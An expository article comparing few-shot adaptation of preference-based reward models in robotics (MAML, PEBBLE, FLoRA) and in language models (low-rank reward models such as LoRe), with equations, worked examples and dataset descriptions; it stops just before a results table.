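# Few-shot personalization of reward models in robotics and in language models

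## Learning a reward from comparisons, for a robot task and for a chatbot user

A reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's behaviour, or a language model's response, by how much a person would prefer it. Engineers train one when nobody can write the score as a formula. The training data are comparisons, in each of which a person picks the better of two behaviours or responses. A policy, the program that moves the robot or writes the text, then learns to produce behaviour or text that scores well. Few-shot adaptation means fitting a pretrained reward model to a new case from a small number of comparisons. Researchers in robotics and in language modelling have both worked on it, mostly for different cases.

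In one kind of task, a robot arm has to reach a point that only its user knows. The user watches pairs of short clips of the arm and says which clip in each pair shows it nearer the point. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, set a task of this kind for a Franka Panda, a common laboratory arm. The arm's only information about the goal's location came from the learned reward.

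A chatbot user gets two replies to a question, one detailed and one short, and picks the short one. Another user would have picked the detailed one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example.

The mathematics is nearly the same in the two cases, but the robot's reward model learns the goal of one task, while the chatbot's learns one user's preferences. The same user may want the arm somewhere else tomorrow, and anyone who wanted it at the same point today would give much the same answers. A user's liking for short replies, however, carries over from one question to the next. Robots can also need to learn personal preferences. Poddar and colleagues mention a household robot that puts away dishes, where every owner wants the plates in a different cupboard. Still, most of the robot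 evidence on few-shot adaptation concerns new tasks, while the language-model evidence mostly concerns new people.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, both fields use a rule from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

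If A scores one point more than B, the chance that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. The rule allows for inconsistent answers, and more of them when the scores are close.

For a robot, A and B are trajectory segments, short runs of states *s* and actions *a*. In their manipulation experiments Hejna and Sadigh use segments of 25 time steps. The reward model scores every step, and the score of a segment is the sum:

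$$P(\text{segment 1} \succ \text{segment 2}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the logistic form again, with two sums in place of two scores. A one-point gap between segments averages only 0.04 points per step, and the person's answer does not show which of the 25 steps produced it.

For a chatbot, the two options are responses to the same prompt *x*, a chosen one and a rejected one:

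$$P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}))}}$$

For language models, the reward is usually one score for the whole text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) scores only finished summaries and gives no reward for the words along the way.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed answers more probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B, so the answers the model rated least probable change its parameters most.

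Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. In an example from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one prompt's two responses score 101 and 100, and another prompt's score 1 and 0. Both pairs imply the same 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and adding a constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change that prediction. A response that scores 100 for one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 for another. Poddar and colleagues add that the rewards learned for different users can span very different ranges, which makes it harder to train a single policy on all of them.

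### Why ten answers need a prior

If an engineer fits a large reward model from scratch to ten answers from a new user, the fit will probably be perfect, but it will be little evidence that the model can predict the user's next answer. Many language-model experiments represent each response as a list of 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest reward model, a weighted sum of those numbers, has 4,096 weights. With so many weights, some setting will reproduce nearly any pattern of ten answers, including one produced by coin flips. Many different settings will fit the same ten answers but give different predictions for the eleventh. Hejna and Sadigh's reward network has three layers of 256 units, and so more than 130,000 weights, and they write that learning a good robot reward from a handful of noisy labels "seems hopeless" without further help.

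Robotics researchers long dealt with this by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features and by choosing the most informative questions. The restriction makes it possible to learn more from ten answers, but Hejna and Sadigh argue that such rewards are too simple for realistic manipulation. Flexible reward models had needed far more data. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

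The alternative is to use earlier cases to learn a prior, which is what the model assumes about a new task or user before any comparison. For a robot, comparisons about opening windows and drawers already show that the hand should approach the handle and that the handle should then move. Opening a door shares much of this, so the user's few answers only need to settle the rest. For a chatbot, comparisons from earlier users can show that tastes differ mainly in a few respects, such as length, tone and formatting, and ten answers may be enough to estimate a new user's preferences in those respects. The prior can take the form of starting parameters that perform well after a few gradient steps (model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML), a few shared base rewards that each user weights differently (a low-rank reward model), or a shared model that takes a hidden description of the user as input.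 All three depend on the new case resembling the earlier ones.

Training on many tasks or users so that a new one needs little data is called meta-learning. The model adapts to a task or user using a set of examples called the support set, and is then evaluated on the query set, which contains other examples from the same task or user. The two sets are kept separate so that a model that has only memorised the support set will do badly on the query set. Hejna and Sadigh use 32 comparisons for each set in pretraining. Roboticists also use "query" to mean a single question put to a person.

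"Task" is also an ambiguous term. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a separate task in the meta-learning sense. This works mathematically, but adapting to a robot's new goal is still different from adapting to a person's unfamiliar taste.

Work on language models also divides people into seen users, whose data trained the shared model, and unseen users, who arrive later. Each unseen user supplies a small support set of comparisons before the test begins, so the model has some information about their preferences.

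The standard baseline is the pooled model, a single Bradley-Terry reward model trained on everyone's data without personalization. It has plenty of data, but it averages over users' preferences where they conflict. How much this matters depends on how much users really differ, which is hard to measure from sparse data. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately by each user's preferences and compared these rankings with the aggregate one. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings, another way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. The wide gap between the two methods suggests that part of the apparent disagreement is noise in the estimates. Even at 0.43, though, users' rankings differ enough from the aggregate to leave considerable room for personalization.

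### How the robot and chatbot experiments differ

What counts as an error depends on whether the model is learning a task or a person's preferences. When Hejna and Sadigh brought in human users, they marked an answer correct only if it agreed with the task's true reward function. Personalization has no true reward function independent of the users, so an answer that most people would not have given may be what the model needs to learn.

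Reward models for robotics and for language also have different starting points. The robot reward models learn from states and actions, and their only prior information about good behaviour comes from the earlier tasks. The language experiments typically begin with a reward model that others have already trained on large amounts of general preference data. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) freezes such a model and trains only a small layer on top of it. Its prior therefore combines general information about what makes a good response with information from earlier users about how tastes vary, and both contribute when it succeeds with few comparisons.

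The supply of pretraining comparisons differs even more between the two settings. In simulation the true reward is known, so a computer can label any pair of segments by comparing their total rewards. Hejna and Sadigh produced 6,000 comparisons for each of 250 task variations (25 for each of 10 manipulation tasks), or 1.5 million in total, without human labels. The computed labels contain no mistakes or differences of opinion. Human comparisons require paid labour, and the Reddit summaries described below came with only about 65,000, less than a twentieth as many.

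Finally, the two fields measure success differently. A robot experiment usually adapts the reward, trains a policy on it, and checks whether the drawer opens or how far from the goal the arm stops. A language experiment usually stops at the reward model and counts how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Bose and colleagues explain that this is because the people behind an existing dataset are no longer around to judge newly written responses. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A reward model can rank most held-out pairs correctly and still give high scores to some odd behaviour, which the policy then learns. A policy can also succeed with a crude reward, provided that the reward generally favours better behaviour.

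### The datasets

*Meta-World* (2019) is a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening doors and closing windows, designed to be varied while sharing structure that a learner can transfer. Its rewards do not depend on any person's preferences. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the tasks can vary in type or in the position of the goal or object. In the benchmark's meta-learning tests, ML10 and ML45, a learner trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is scored by its mean success rate on five held-out tasks. Hejna and Sadigh used a slightly altered version of ML10, pretraining on 10 tasks and testing on six others.

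Reddit TLDR comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who released 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, along with evaluation data. Each comparison identifies the human worker who made it, and later researchers use this information for personalization. Stiennon and colleagues were not interested in the workers' individual tastes. They used detailed instructions and regular feedback to train the workers to judge as the researchers did. Workers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The remaining differences between workers reflect both taste and inconsistency, and probably understate how much untrained readers would disagree.

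PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, was designed to capture disagreement. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider, which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Two ratings of answers to the same message make a comparison. Every rating is linked to a participant's profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) includes an experiment with humans and also uses these profiles to prompt a language model to stand in for the participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample, all of it English-speaking, still skews White, Western and educated. They also instructed the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly to stop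 length from swaying the ratings, so it is hard to tell from the ratings whether a participant prefers short replies or detailed ones.

PersonalLLM has real responses and simulated users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score them all. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores:

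$$R^i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x, y)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A very small concentration parameter puts nearly all of each user's weight on one of the ten reward models, while a large one gives users similar weights.

Bose and colleagues divided the three language datasets as follows.

| Dataset | Seen users | Unseen users | Comparisons per seen user | Comparisons for adapting to an unseen user |
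|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 9 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| PRISM | 643 | 643 | 3.84 on average | 3.87 on average |

In both datasets with real people, the shared model uses between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons to learn how people differ. The experimenters chose that limit for Reddit TLDR. The 40 workers whom Bose and colleagues kept had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, and the split uses only a small sample of those pairs. PRISM has many more people but very few comparisons from each.

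Accuracy is also much higher on simulated users than on real ones. The method of Xu and colleagues, which had the highest average accuracy of the eight they tested, predicts 95.5% of held-out comparisons for unseen simulated users in PersonalLLM and about 70% for unseen real workers in Reddit TLDR. A worker's answers may change with the time of day, unlike a simulated user's, which follow from a formula. Zollo and colleagues present PersonalLLM as a demanding testbed for developing methods, not as a faithful picture of human behaviour. Their formula is a weighted sum of a few shared rewards, the same form as a low-rank reward model, which gives low-rank methods an advantage on PersonalLLM that they may not have with real people.

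## Robot reward models that adapt by a few gradient steps

Roboticists meta-learned rewards from demonstrations before they did so from comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs a task and the learner searches for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Many rewards can explain one or two demonstrations. If the expert opens a single door, the reward might depend on the handle, the angle of the door or where the hand came to rest, and a flexible neural network can represent all of these.

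*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) uses demonstrations of other tasks to narrow down the candidate reward models. In its example, a robot moving around a home takes different routes for different tasks but should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. A reward model that already includes these requirements only has to learn the route.

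### How MAML finds a starting point

To learn such a prior, Xu and colleagues used MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine had introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters θ and has an inner and an outer step. The inner step adapts θ to one task *i* by moving against the gradient of the loss on that task's support set, with step size α:

$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

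The outer step measures the loss of the adapted parameters on the query set and adjusts θ to reduce the total over all tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\phi_i)$$

Since φ depends on the starting point θ, computing the outer gradient requires applying the chain rule through the inner step. The outer gradient therefore depends on how each task's gradient would change if θ moved.

The best starting point for adaptation can be far from the parameters that fit all the tasks best on average. Suppose a model has one parameter and two tasks, with losses ½θ² and 4.5(θ − 1)². The sum of the losses is lowest at θ = 0.9, close to the second task's optimum of 1, because the second loss is much steeper. If the model instead adapts to each task separately with one gradient step at learning rate α = 0.1, the step removes nine tenths of the error on the steep task but only one tenth on the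 shallow one, so it's better to start close to the shallow task's optimum of 0. The best start is θ = 0.1, which leaves a total loss of 0.04 after adaptation, compared with 0.33 when starting from 0.9.

By the same reasoning, a reward model's starting parameters need to contain only what the model can't learn from a few answers. They can leave open the position of a goal, for example, because a few answers are enough to learn it.

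### From demonstrations to comparisons

Learning from demonstrations has a computational cost that comparisons avoid. Xu and colleagues assumed that an expert follows a trajectory τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward *R*(τ):

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp R(\tau)\, d\tau$$

*Z* is the sum of exp *R* over every trajectory the expert could have followed. To compute the gradient of this loss, the learner has to find the best policy for the current reward, and find it again every time the reward changes. MAML needs such a gradient in both its inner and outer steps.

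Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, pointed out that this had limited the method to problems with few enough states to list in a table. Their method adapts without gradient steps on the reward. One network infers a context variable, a hidden description of the task, from a single demonstration, and the reward model takes this variable as an extra input. They trained a policy alongside the reward to supply sample trajectories, which let them apply the method to simulated mazes and robots with continuous movement. The reward model could have learned to ignore the extra input, so they added a training term that strengthens the statistical link between the context variable and the behaviour the reward produces.

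A person comparing two segments chooses between them instead of among all possible trajectories, so *Z* has only two terms and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry rule for segments. Fitting a reward to comparisons is ordinary classification and doesn't require solving for a policy, so MAML applies here almost unchanged. Hejna and Sadigh applied MAML this way in December 2022 and, to their knowledge, were the first.

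### PEBBLE

Hejna and Sadigh built on *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) and measured their savings against it. PEBBLE was designed to get more out of each answer without data from other tasks. The robot first explores without a task, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips a person sees therefore contain varied and coherent movement, which is easier to judge than the random motion of an untrained policy. PEBBLE then alternates between fitting the reward model to the person's answers and training the policy on the new reward.

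The policy learner is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores the robot's past steps and trains on them repeatedly. Each stored step includes a reward, which goes out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all stored rewards after each update of the reward model. This relabelling improved performance considerably in Lee and colleagues' test on a simulated four-legged walker.

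With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well on simulated locomotion tasks as SAC with the true reward. Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves, teaching a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged walker to wave a front leg with 200. A few dozen answers can therefore be enough for some behaviours, even without training on earlier tasks.

According to Hejna and Sadigh, manipulation had required far more feedback, up to 50,000 computed answers for some Meta-World tasks. They point out that many of these tasks come in stages. A person can't usefully judge where the arm puts a block until the arm has learned to pick the block up.

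### Hejna and Sadigh's algorithm

Hejna and Sadigh replaced the free exploration with pretraining on earlier tasks. For each of their 250 task variations, they ran 52 episodes in simulation: 15 with a scripted expert for that variation, 25 with experts for other variations of the same task, 10 with experts for different tasks, and two with random actions. The 1.5 million computer-labelled comparisons used to train the reward model came from these episodes, so they included near misses as well as successes and failures.

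They also suggest two options for when the earlier tasks' rewards are unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning could recover the rewards from existing policies, or the labels could simply favour behaviour from a task's own policy over behaviour from other tasks' policies.

Write ψ for the reward model's parameters, *D*ᵢ for the comparisons from task *i*, and *L* for the comparison loss. MAML's inner and outer updates become:

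$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i, D_i)$$

Each update used four tasks. The outer step size β was 0.0001. The inner step size α was 0.001, and training adjusted it along with the parameters.

On a new task the robot starts acting straight away. In the Meta-World experiments with computed answers, the algorithm stopped every 5,000 steps to do the following:

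1. Collect answers to 8 to 20 new comparisons, after the first session mainly ones on which three copies of the reward model disagree, and add them to the new task's dataset.
2. Reset the reward model to its pretrained parameters ψ.
3. Take up to 40 gradient steps on all the answers collected so far, and stop once the model gets 95% of them right. If it falls short after 40 steps, continue with Adam, a standard optimiser.
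4. Resume training the policy with SAC.

Here, SAC stores steps without rewards. The current reward model scores each batch that SAC draws for training, which has the same effect as PEBBLE's relabelling.

The updates above prepare the model for a single gradient step. Adapting it with forty steps, and an ordinary optimiser as a fallback, can move it well beyond the range pretraining optimised it for. The phrase "a few gradient steps" therefore describes the pretraining objective better than the adaptation.

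### Why the reward model returns to its pretrained weights

The reset discards the adapted weights but keeps all the answers. To test whether the reset helps, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline called Init, which starts from the same pretrained weights but continues training from the latest weights after each session. Init generally did better than PEBBLE on the Meta-World tasks and worse than the method with the reset.

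One reason is that MAML optimised only ψ as a starting point for gradient steps. The window-closing task took 200 comparisons in sessions of eight, so the Init model went through 25 rounds of training, and each round after the first started from parameters that MAML had not optimised.

The order of the answers also matters. Early clips come from a policy that has barely begun to learn, and many settings of the weights will fit the first eight answers. Continued training builds on whichever of these settings it found. As the policy improves, later clips show different behaviour, and the reward that best fits the data changes. After a reset, the model starts from the prior and fits early and late answers together. Hejna and Sadigh give much the same explanation.

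However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reset. Init also used Adam throughout, while the full method used MAML's learned step sizes, so some of the difference may come from the optimiser. On a simpler problem, in which a simulated cheetah had to run at a new speed, Init performed about as well as the full method and ended slightly lower on two of three question schedules.

None of the baselines pretrained a reward model on the same 1.5 million comparisons in the ordinary way, without MAML. So the results show that data from earlier tasks help a great deal, but not how much of the benefit depends on meta-learning.

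### Results in simulation

On each of the six Meta-World tasks held out from pretraining, Hejna and Sadigh allowed their method a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum budget.

| New task | Comparisons for Hejna and Sadigh's method | PEBBLE's full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
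| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

For Drawer Open their text gives PEBBLE's requirement as 25,000, while their schedule implies 20,000.

Hejna and Sadigh's method reached success rates near 100% on almost all of the tasks. The exception was Button Press, the only task where it ended up below SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful on the smaller budget. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, Hejna and Sadigh could halve their budget again with very little loss in performance.

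For this comparison, they set PEBBLE's segment length to 25 steps and updated its reward model more often. They found that these changes improved its results. They also left out its initial exploration, one of its two main ingredients, because they had found it made little difference on manipulation tasks.

It is generous to call 2,500 comparisons "few-shot", and Hejna and Sadigh concede that the hardest tasks still need more answers than they would like. The saving also depends on pretraining comparisons being easy to obtain. Across the six tasks, the method saved about 93,000 comparisons, or 15,500 per task, after pretraining on 1.5 million. If people had to answer the pretraining questions too, the method would need nearly a hundred new tasks to break even. In simulation, a computer answers them with negligible effort.

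The method needed far fewer comparisons for the running cheetah. After pretraining on ten other speeds, it learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE fell far short with 1,000. The earlier tasks differed from the new one only in target speed, so there was little left to learn.

Hejna and Sadigh used the same cheetah to compare preferences with examples of success, another way to specify a task. A method that learns from examples performed worse than the preference-based method, even with 200 states from an expert runner. When the examples were random states with the speed edited to the right value, it failed completely. Someone who wants a robot to run at a certain speed can easily say which of two clips is closer, but would struggle to specify the joint positions of a correct stride.

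### Human answers and a real arm

The smaller number of questions made it practical to have a person answer them. One expert user, who knew the benchmarks well, trained policies on four tasks. In the two simplest, a point or a two-jointed arm had to reach an unknown goal. Including those the user skipped, there were 36 questions for the point, 48 for the arm, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. The sessions took between about 22 minutes and an hour, and in each the user trained four policies side by side, two with each method.

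The meta-learned reward did better than PEBBLE on both goal-reaching tasks and on Window Close, which PEBBLE couldn't solve. On Door Close, PEBBLE made real progress by slamming the arm into the door, whereas the learned prior favoured taking hold of the handle first. The user found the meta-learned model's questions easier to answer on the two Meta-World tasks, because its prior drew the arm towards objects early on, which made the two clips in a pair more likely to differ visibly.

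Hejna and Sadigh then compared four users on the two-jointed arm, with 48 answers for each policy. The meta-learned reward beat PEBBLE for all four, and it held up well until a user's agreement with the true reward dropped below about 75%. All four users were trying to communicate a goal that the experimenters had set, so they differed in accuracy, and the experiment provides no evidence about adapting to a person's taste.

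For the Franka arm, Hejna and Sadigh returned to using computed answers. They trained the policies in simulation, with 200 comparisons for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, then ran them on the real robot. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in metres.

| Task | Hejna and Sadigh's method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.105 ± 0.056 |
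| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.067 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 ± 0.175 | 0.280 ± 0.065 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 ± 0.035 | 0.173 ± 0.097 |

Policies trained with the meta-learned reward came closer to the goal in every row, but the spreads are wide and each reaching result rests on only four training runs. Hejna and Sadigh defined success as within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The average errors exceed these limits in all four cases. Some of the error may come from moving the policies to a real robot after they had run only in simulation. The real-robot results are stronger evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for the claim that either one had learned the task.

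### Later robot reward models

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of labels that the prior requires, or to obtain the prior from somewhere else. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested Hejna and Sadigh's method, pretraining it on only 100 human answers for each of three earlier tasks and then giving it 100 on the new one. It performed poorly on every task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of earlier data and say that the original used roughly ten thousand labels across ten tasks. Hejna and Sadigh report using 1.5 million, which is 5,000 times as many as in the retest's pretraining. The retest shows that a few hundred earlier answers are too few for the method, but not how many it needs.

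Wang and colleagues' own method needs no human preference labels for the new task. One network turns each segment into a short vector, and a second compresses the difference between the two vectors in a pair into a code. Training pushes the codes from different tasks towards the same average and spread, while preserving which segment the person preferred. When the robot starts a new task, the method matches unlabelled pairs of its segments with labelled pairs from earlier tasks whose codes have a similar arrangement. Each new pair gets its label from its matches. The label counts for less if the matches disagree, or if the pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data. A reward model pretrained on the earlier tasks then learns from these labels.

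In simulation, this did as well as training with labels computed from the true reward, and sometimes better. On a real Kinova arm, policies trained this way stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. An earlier method that also transfers labels, but matches raw trajectories, succeeded in 2 and 1. Transferred labels can capture widely shared preferences, such as for direct and smooth movement. But without answers from the new user, the method can't learn where that user wants the arm to go.

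Other researchers have drawn on demonstrations or on vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds prior knowledge to PEBBLE, in one version a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human answers with those of a vision-language model. On five Meta-World tasks, it matched or exceeded PEBBLE with half as many human annotations. That is a much smaller reduction than Hejna and Sadigh's factor of 20, but the method doesn't depend on a large set of labelled robot tasks.

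General pretrained reward models have taken this furthest. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. These models take a task description, often a written instruction, and evidence of what the robot did, often video. An engineer can switch to a new task by changing the description, and may not need to collect any comparisons.

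*RoboReward* (2026) presents models that grade a finished attempt, on a scale of 1 to 5 according to Liang and colleagues. *Robometer* (2026) presents a model that scores progress and success in every frame of a video. Its dataset, according to Liang and colleagues, has more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. Its training still includes comparisons between whole trajectories, but these now help build one shared model instead of fitting it to each new task.

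Liang and colleagues tested 27 of these evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked complete attempts well enough to select good ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable and tended to track elapsed time in the video, even when the robot had undone its earlier work. None of the evaluators' outputs indicated that the camera had missed the decisive moment. A policy that learns from a reward at every step depends on moment-by-moment scores, so an evaluator that selects good attempts well may still provide a poor training signal.

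These models adapt to tasks, and their standard inputs include nothing about the user. Two people who give the same instruction for the same video get the same score, so a personal preference affects the score only if the user writes it into the instruction. Liang and colleagues describe Freeform Preference Learning, in which annotators compare robot behaviour on qualities they name themselves. This captures more of what people care about, but learning a named quality is different from fitting a reward to one person.

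*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) came closer to personal adaptation. It aimed to keep a robot doing its original task but in the style a user prefers, such as closing a drawer from the right-hand side. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model did not need to preserve an old goal once it had a new one, but here the robot must still achieve the original goal. When Marta and colleagues fine-tuned a whole reward model on 200 comparisons about which side to close the drawer from, it gave high scores only to a narrow range of states and lost much of what it had learned about closing drawers. A robot trained on it might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer.

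Their solution freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each layer:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*W*₀ is the layer's original weight matrix, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. With the size they used, a 256 by 256 layer has 65,536 frozen weights and 8,192 new ones. The correction starts at zero, so the reward model initially behaves as it did before. Low-rank adaptation is different from a low-rank reward model, which combines a few shared base rewards using separate weights for each user.

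The method often needed fewer than 100 comparisons, and its combined score for task and style averaged about 19% higher than the alternatives. Marta and colleagues also ran it on real robots. A Franka arm learned to close a drawer slowly, and a four-legged Spot learned to stay on one side of the person it was following. A program made the comparisons in all of these experiments, with about 10% deliberate errors in simulation. On the real-robot tasks, Marta and colleagues saw no difference when they made the comparisons themselves. They had written each style in advance as a reward function, so the experiments didn't test whether the method can learn the differing tastes of real users.

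## Language-model reward models that adapt by a few weights per user

FLoRA's correction to a single layer of a robot's reward model added 8,192 weights. A low-rank reward model for a chatbot rarely has more than a few dozen weights per user. A shared network, trained on earlier users' comparisons, turns each response into a short list of base rewards, and the user's weights set how much each one counts.

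The idea comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. These systems use a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and each cell holds how much the user likes the item. Most cells are empty because each user has judged only a few items. The usual way to fill them is to assume that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few shared rows. A table of 1,000 users and 10,000 items has 10 million cells. If five shared rows are enough, 55,000 numbers describe the whole table, with 50,000 for the shared rows and 5,000 for the users' weights.

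For a language model, as Bose and colleagues point out, the table would need a column for every possible prompt and response. Their method, LoRe, therefore replaces the shared rows with a network that can score any text. Given a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the network produces *B* base rewards, and user *i*'s reward is their weighted sum:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\, R_b(x, y)$$

Each user's weights are never negative and add up to one. In the experiments, the only trained part of the network is a matrix that turns the frozen reward model's 4,096 numbers per response into base rewards. With ten base rewards, the matrix has 40,960 weights, and each user adds ten more. Bose and colleagues considered between 2 and 50 base rewards and chose the number by testing on held-out data.

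### Joint training and the fit for a new user

Nobody specifies what the base rewards should measure. LoRe learns them together with the weights of all the seen users, by minimising

$$\min_{\phi,\,\{w_i\}} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{seen}} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \,\in\, D_i} \ell\left( w_i^\top \left[ R_\phi(x, y_c) - R_\phi(x, y_r) \right] \right)$$

Here φ denotes the shared network's learned parameters, *D*ᵢ is the set of user *i*'s comparisons, and *y_c* and *y_r* are the chosen and rejected responses. The function ℓ(*z*) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the Bradley-Terry loss. Dividing by the size of *D*ᵢ gives every user the same influence, however many comparisons they supplied. If *B* is 1, each user has a single weight, fixed at 1, and the result is a pooled model.

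The training data must identify which comparisons came from the same user, but an anonymous ID number for each user is enough. Several base rewards can improve on a single one only because different users' answers call for different weights.

For a new user, LoRe freezes φ and fits only the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \,\in\, D_{\text{new}}} \ell\left( w^\top \left[ R_\phi(x, y_c) - R_\phi(x, y_r) \right] \right)$$

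Fitting a user's weights in LoRe is logistic regression with *B* inputs. The problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Hejna and Sadigh had to return their robot reward model to its pretrained weights before each round of fitting, because the result depended on where the gradient steps began. LoRe can refit the weights after each new answer without this reset.

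LoRe is different from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the fine-tuning technique behind FLoRA. An engineer could use LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of a reward model for each user, without any base rewards. LoRA can also be used within LoRe. Bose and colleagues suggest it as one way to fine-tune the earlier layers of the shared network while the network learns the base rewards. The LoRA correction would then be the same for all users.

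### A worked example

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for plain language, and a new user has weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The user answers three questions. In the first, the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one for detail and one point lower for plain language. The differences for the three answers are (2, −1), (1, −2) and (1, 0). The last row of the table shows what happens if the user later sees the first question again and gives the opposite answer.

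| Answer | Chosen minus rejected, by base reward | Chosen minus rejected, in the user's reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, −1) | 3*w* − 1 |
| Second | (1, −2) | 3*w* − 2 |
| Third | (1, 0) | *w* |
| First question, answered the opposite way | (−2, 1) | 1 − 3*w* |

For the first three answers, the difference in the user's reward grows with *w*. Raising *w* makes all three answers more probable, so the best fit is *w* = 1, the highest value allowed. This fit implies that the user cares only about detail, but the evidence is weak, since a user who weighted both base rewards equally would give the same three answers about 15% of the time.

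The fourth answer becomes less probable as *w* rises. The total loss is now lowest where its pull balances that of the other three. With σ for the logistic function, the condition is

$$3\,\sigma(3w - 1) = 3\,\sigma(1 - 3w) + 3\,\sigma(2 - 3w) + \sigma(-w)$$

Both sides equal about 2.32 at *w* ≈ 0.74, so a single contrary answer has moved about a quarter of the total weight to the other base reward. On the second question, the predicted probability of the user's choice drops from 73% to 56%, even though the user did not change that answer.

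Instead of cancelling out, the two opposite answers to the first question pull *w* towards 1/3. At that value the model scores the two responses equally, which makes the pair of answers most probable. The model has no way to distinguish a slip from a user who really cares about plain language. More answers reduce the effect of a contrary one. If the user had given each of the first three answers twice, on similar questions, one contrary answer would have left *w* at 1.

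Without the limit on the weights, the first three answers would increase the weight on detail indefinitely, because larger rewards always make answers consistent with them look more probable.

### LoRe on simulated users

The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model predicted correctly for the 1,000 unseen PersonalLLM users in Bose and colleagues' test. LoRe had nine comparisons from each user.

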